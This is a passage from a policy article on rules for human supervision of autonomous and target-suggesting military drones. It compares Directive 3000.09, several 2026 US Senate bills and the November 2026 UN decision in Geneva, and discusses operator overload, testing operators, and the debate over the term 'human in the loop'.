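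Coons and Reed's bill would also exempt some weapons that nobody monitors continuously. The secretary of defence would have to find that such a weapon was safer and more reliable than the supervised alternatives, and any defence committee in Congress could block the exemption within 30 days. The exemption is reasonable in principle, because supervision does not always make a weapon safer, as the Patriot showed. But the comparison would depend heavily on how the supervised weapon was staffed, since an autonomous drone could easily look safer than one whose operator was trying to supervise nine others.

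Each approval under that bill would last three years. Drake estimates that drones in Ukraine need new software, sensors or radios every six to 12 weeks, which would mean 13 to 26 rounds of changes before the approval expired. The bill requires tests of later changes to ensure that critical safety features still work, but an update that doubled the number of suggestions per hour might pass those tests and still overload the operator.

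Two other bills deal more directly with machine-suggested targets. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would require systems that recommend targets to inform operators about the quality of the underlying data in real time or close to it. A warning that the record was years old could have helped the people who approved the Minab strike. Under the same bill, a drone that lost its link could attack only targets that an operator had already selected, which would allow Ukrainian-style lock-on but not a search of an approved area. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would require senior approval before the armed forces used AI to recommend targets for lethal strikes. This would remove much of the directive's exemption for suggestion-only systems.

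Neither the directive nor the bills by Kelly and by Coons and Reed limit the number of vehicles per person, decisions per hour or hours per shift, and none of the three sets a minimum time for reviewing a target. They do contain some requirements for testing people and machines together:

| Text | Would it cover a drone that only suggests targets? | Test of the operator with the machine |
|---|---|---|
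| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, but without the senior review | Realistic tests for all; officials check that people can exercise judgement only in the senior review |
| Kelly's bill | Yes for design and training, but not for certification | Published benchmarks for "human-machine team performance" |
| Coons and Reed's bill | Probably, at least for its AI | Officials check that people can exercise judgement before the forces use the system |
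| Schiff's bill | Yes, explicitly | Tests "may" check that operators have enough time and can reject suggestions |

Schiff's bill includes the question raised by the experiments on automation bias, but the word "may" lets testers skip it. Kelly's benchmarks would be compulsory, and the Pentagon's testing office would have 18 months to publish them. That office would decide what they measure, so a benchmark could cover how quickly a team strikes its targets but not how often it strikes the wrong ones.

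### How a test could replace a fixed number

Planting harmless objects among the suggestions, as buyers could do in a demonstration, would also provide an inexpensive benchmark. With 20 planted objects, the fresh reviewer in the earlier example would catch about 16 and the overloaded one about 6. With a gap that large, the overloaded reviewer would rarely match the fresh one by luck. If an operator did well with three drones and badly with six, the unit would have grounds to limit the number of drones per operator for that system and kind of mission.

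Setting each system's limit by a test would answer the American objection that the right level of judgement depends on context. It would also be fairer than a cap on the number of aircraft, like the one in US civil aviation. Its main weakness is that people behave differently when they know they are being tested. An operator who expects 20 planted mistakes will look harder than one who has seen only correct suggestions for a month, so testers would have to hide the mistakes in ordinary exercises.

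Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the testing office's funding by two-thirds, just as the Senate committee wanted to give the office more work. With so few staff, it might test whatever is easiest, such as whether an "abort" button works.

The Pentagon could set limits without waiting for Congress. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on plans for a new command that Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. The Senate committee wanted a similar command to develop training and doctrine for autonomous systems, and such doctrine could cap the number of armed drones one person may run.

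### The UN decision of November 2026

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draw up a text, but that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. According to Just Security, the UN's New Agenda for Peace had called for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026, about two years before the experts' text is due.

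The draft that experts were discussing in 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This wording is almost as flexible as the American standard, but the draft also mentioned ways to keep control, such as limiting a weapon's targets, area and time of operation.

The International Committee of the Red Cross has asked for firmer rules since 2021. It wants governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and wants people to supervise them effectively and be able to intervene in time. A limit on scale could restrict how many attacks one person oversees, but the Red Cross has not proposed a figure.

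Both proposals cover weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, so a drone that waits for approval would fall outside them, even if the approval is rushed. The law of armed conflict still applies to the drone's operator. Under that law, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military.

If a commander gives one operator too many drones to check each target properly, a lawyer could defend a hasty approval by arguing that a longer check was not feasible. That defence should carry little weight when the commander could have assigned more operators. Rules that specified a minimum check would make this defence harder to use, because the commander would know before the mission how many operators it needed.

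### The dispute over the word "loop"

Directive 3000.09 does not use the phrase "human in the loop", and some military lawyers, DiNapoli among them, want others to drop it too. The broader argument is that the most important judgement often comes before launch. Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy radars in an empty stretch of desert for the next 20 minutes. The commander has considered the type of target, the place, the time and the danger to civilians. Someone who later glances at a picture of a radar and presses "approve" may add very little. Calling only the second person "in the loop" overstates the importance of that approval relative to the planning.

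Under the directive, a weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or request the operator's input before continuing.

Supporters of the approval step want the final decision to stay with a person. In its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation urged Congress to ensure that members of the armed forces hold "final decision-making authority" over the use of lethal autonomous weapons. An operator who looks just before the strike may see civilians who arrived after the commander decided. The loop terms also give inspectors a definite test, which is whether the weapon fires when the operator does nothing. Inspectors can't test for "appropriate" judgement until someone defines it.

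Decisions made before launch can rest on outdated information, as in Minab, so a rule could limit how old the information about a target may be when the weapon hits it. Neither the loop terms nor the word "appropriate" covers the age of information. The limit would apply equally to a commander who approves an area and an operator who approves a truck.

A further problem for both sets of terms, according to Just Security, is that AI is increasingly used before anyone aims a weapon. A Tomahawk that flies to coordinates a person has approved from a software-generated list would probably count as semi-autonomous under the directive, and most people would call the approver "in the loop". Both descriptions could apply even if the approver had only a few seconds to decide and a ten-year-old record to go on.
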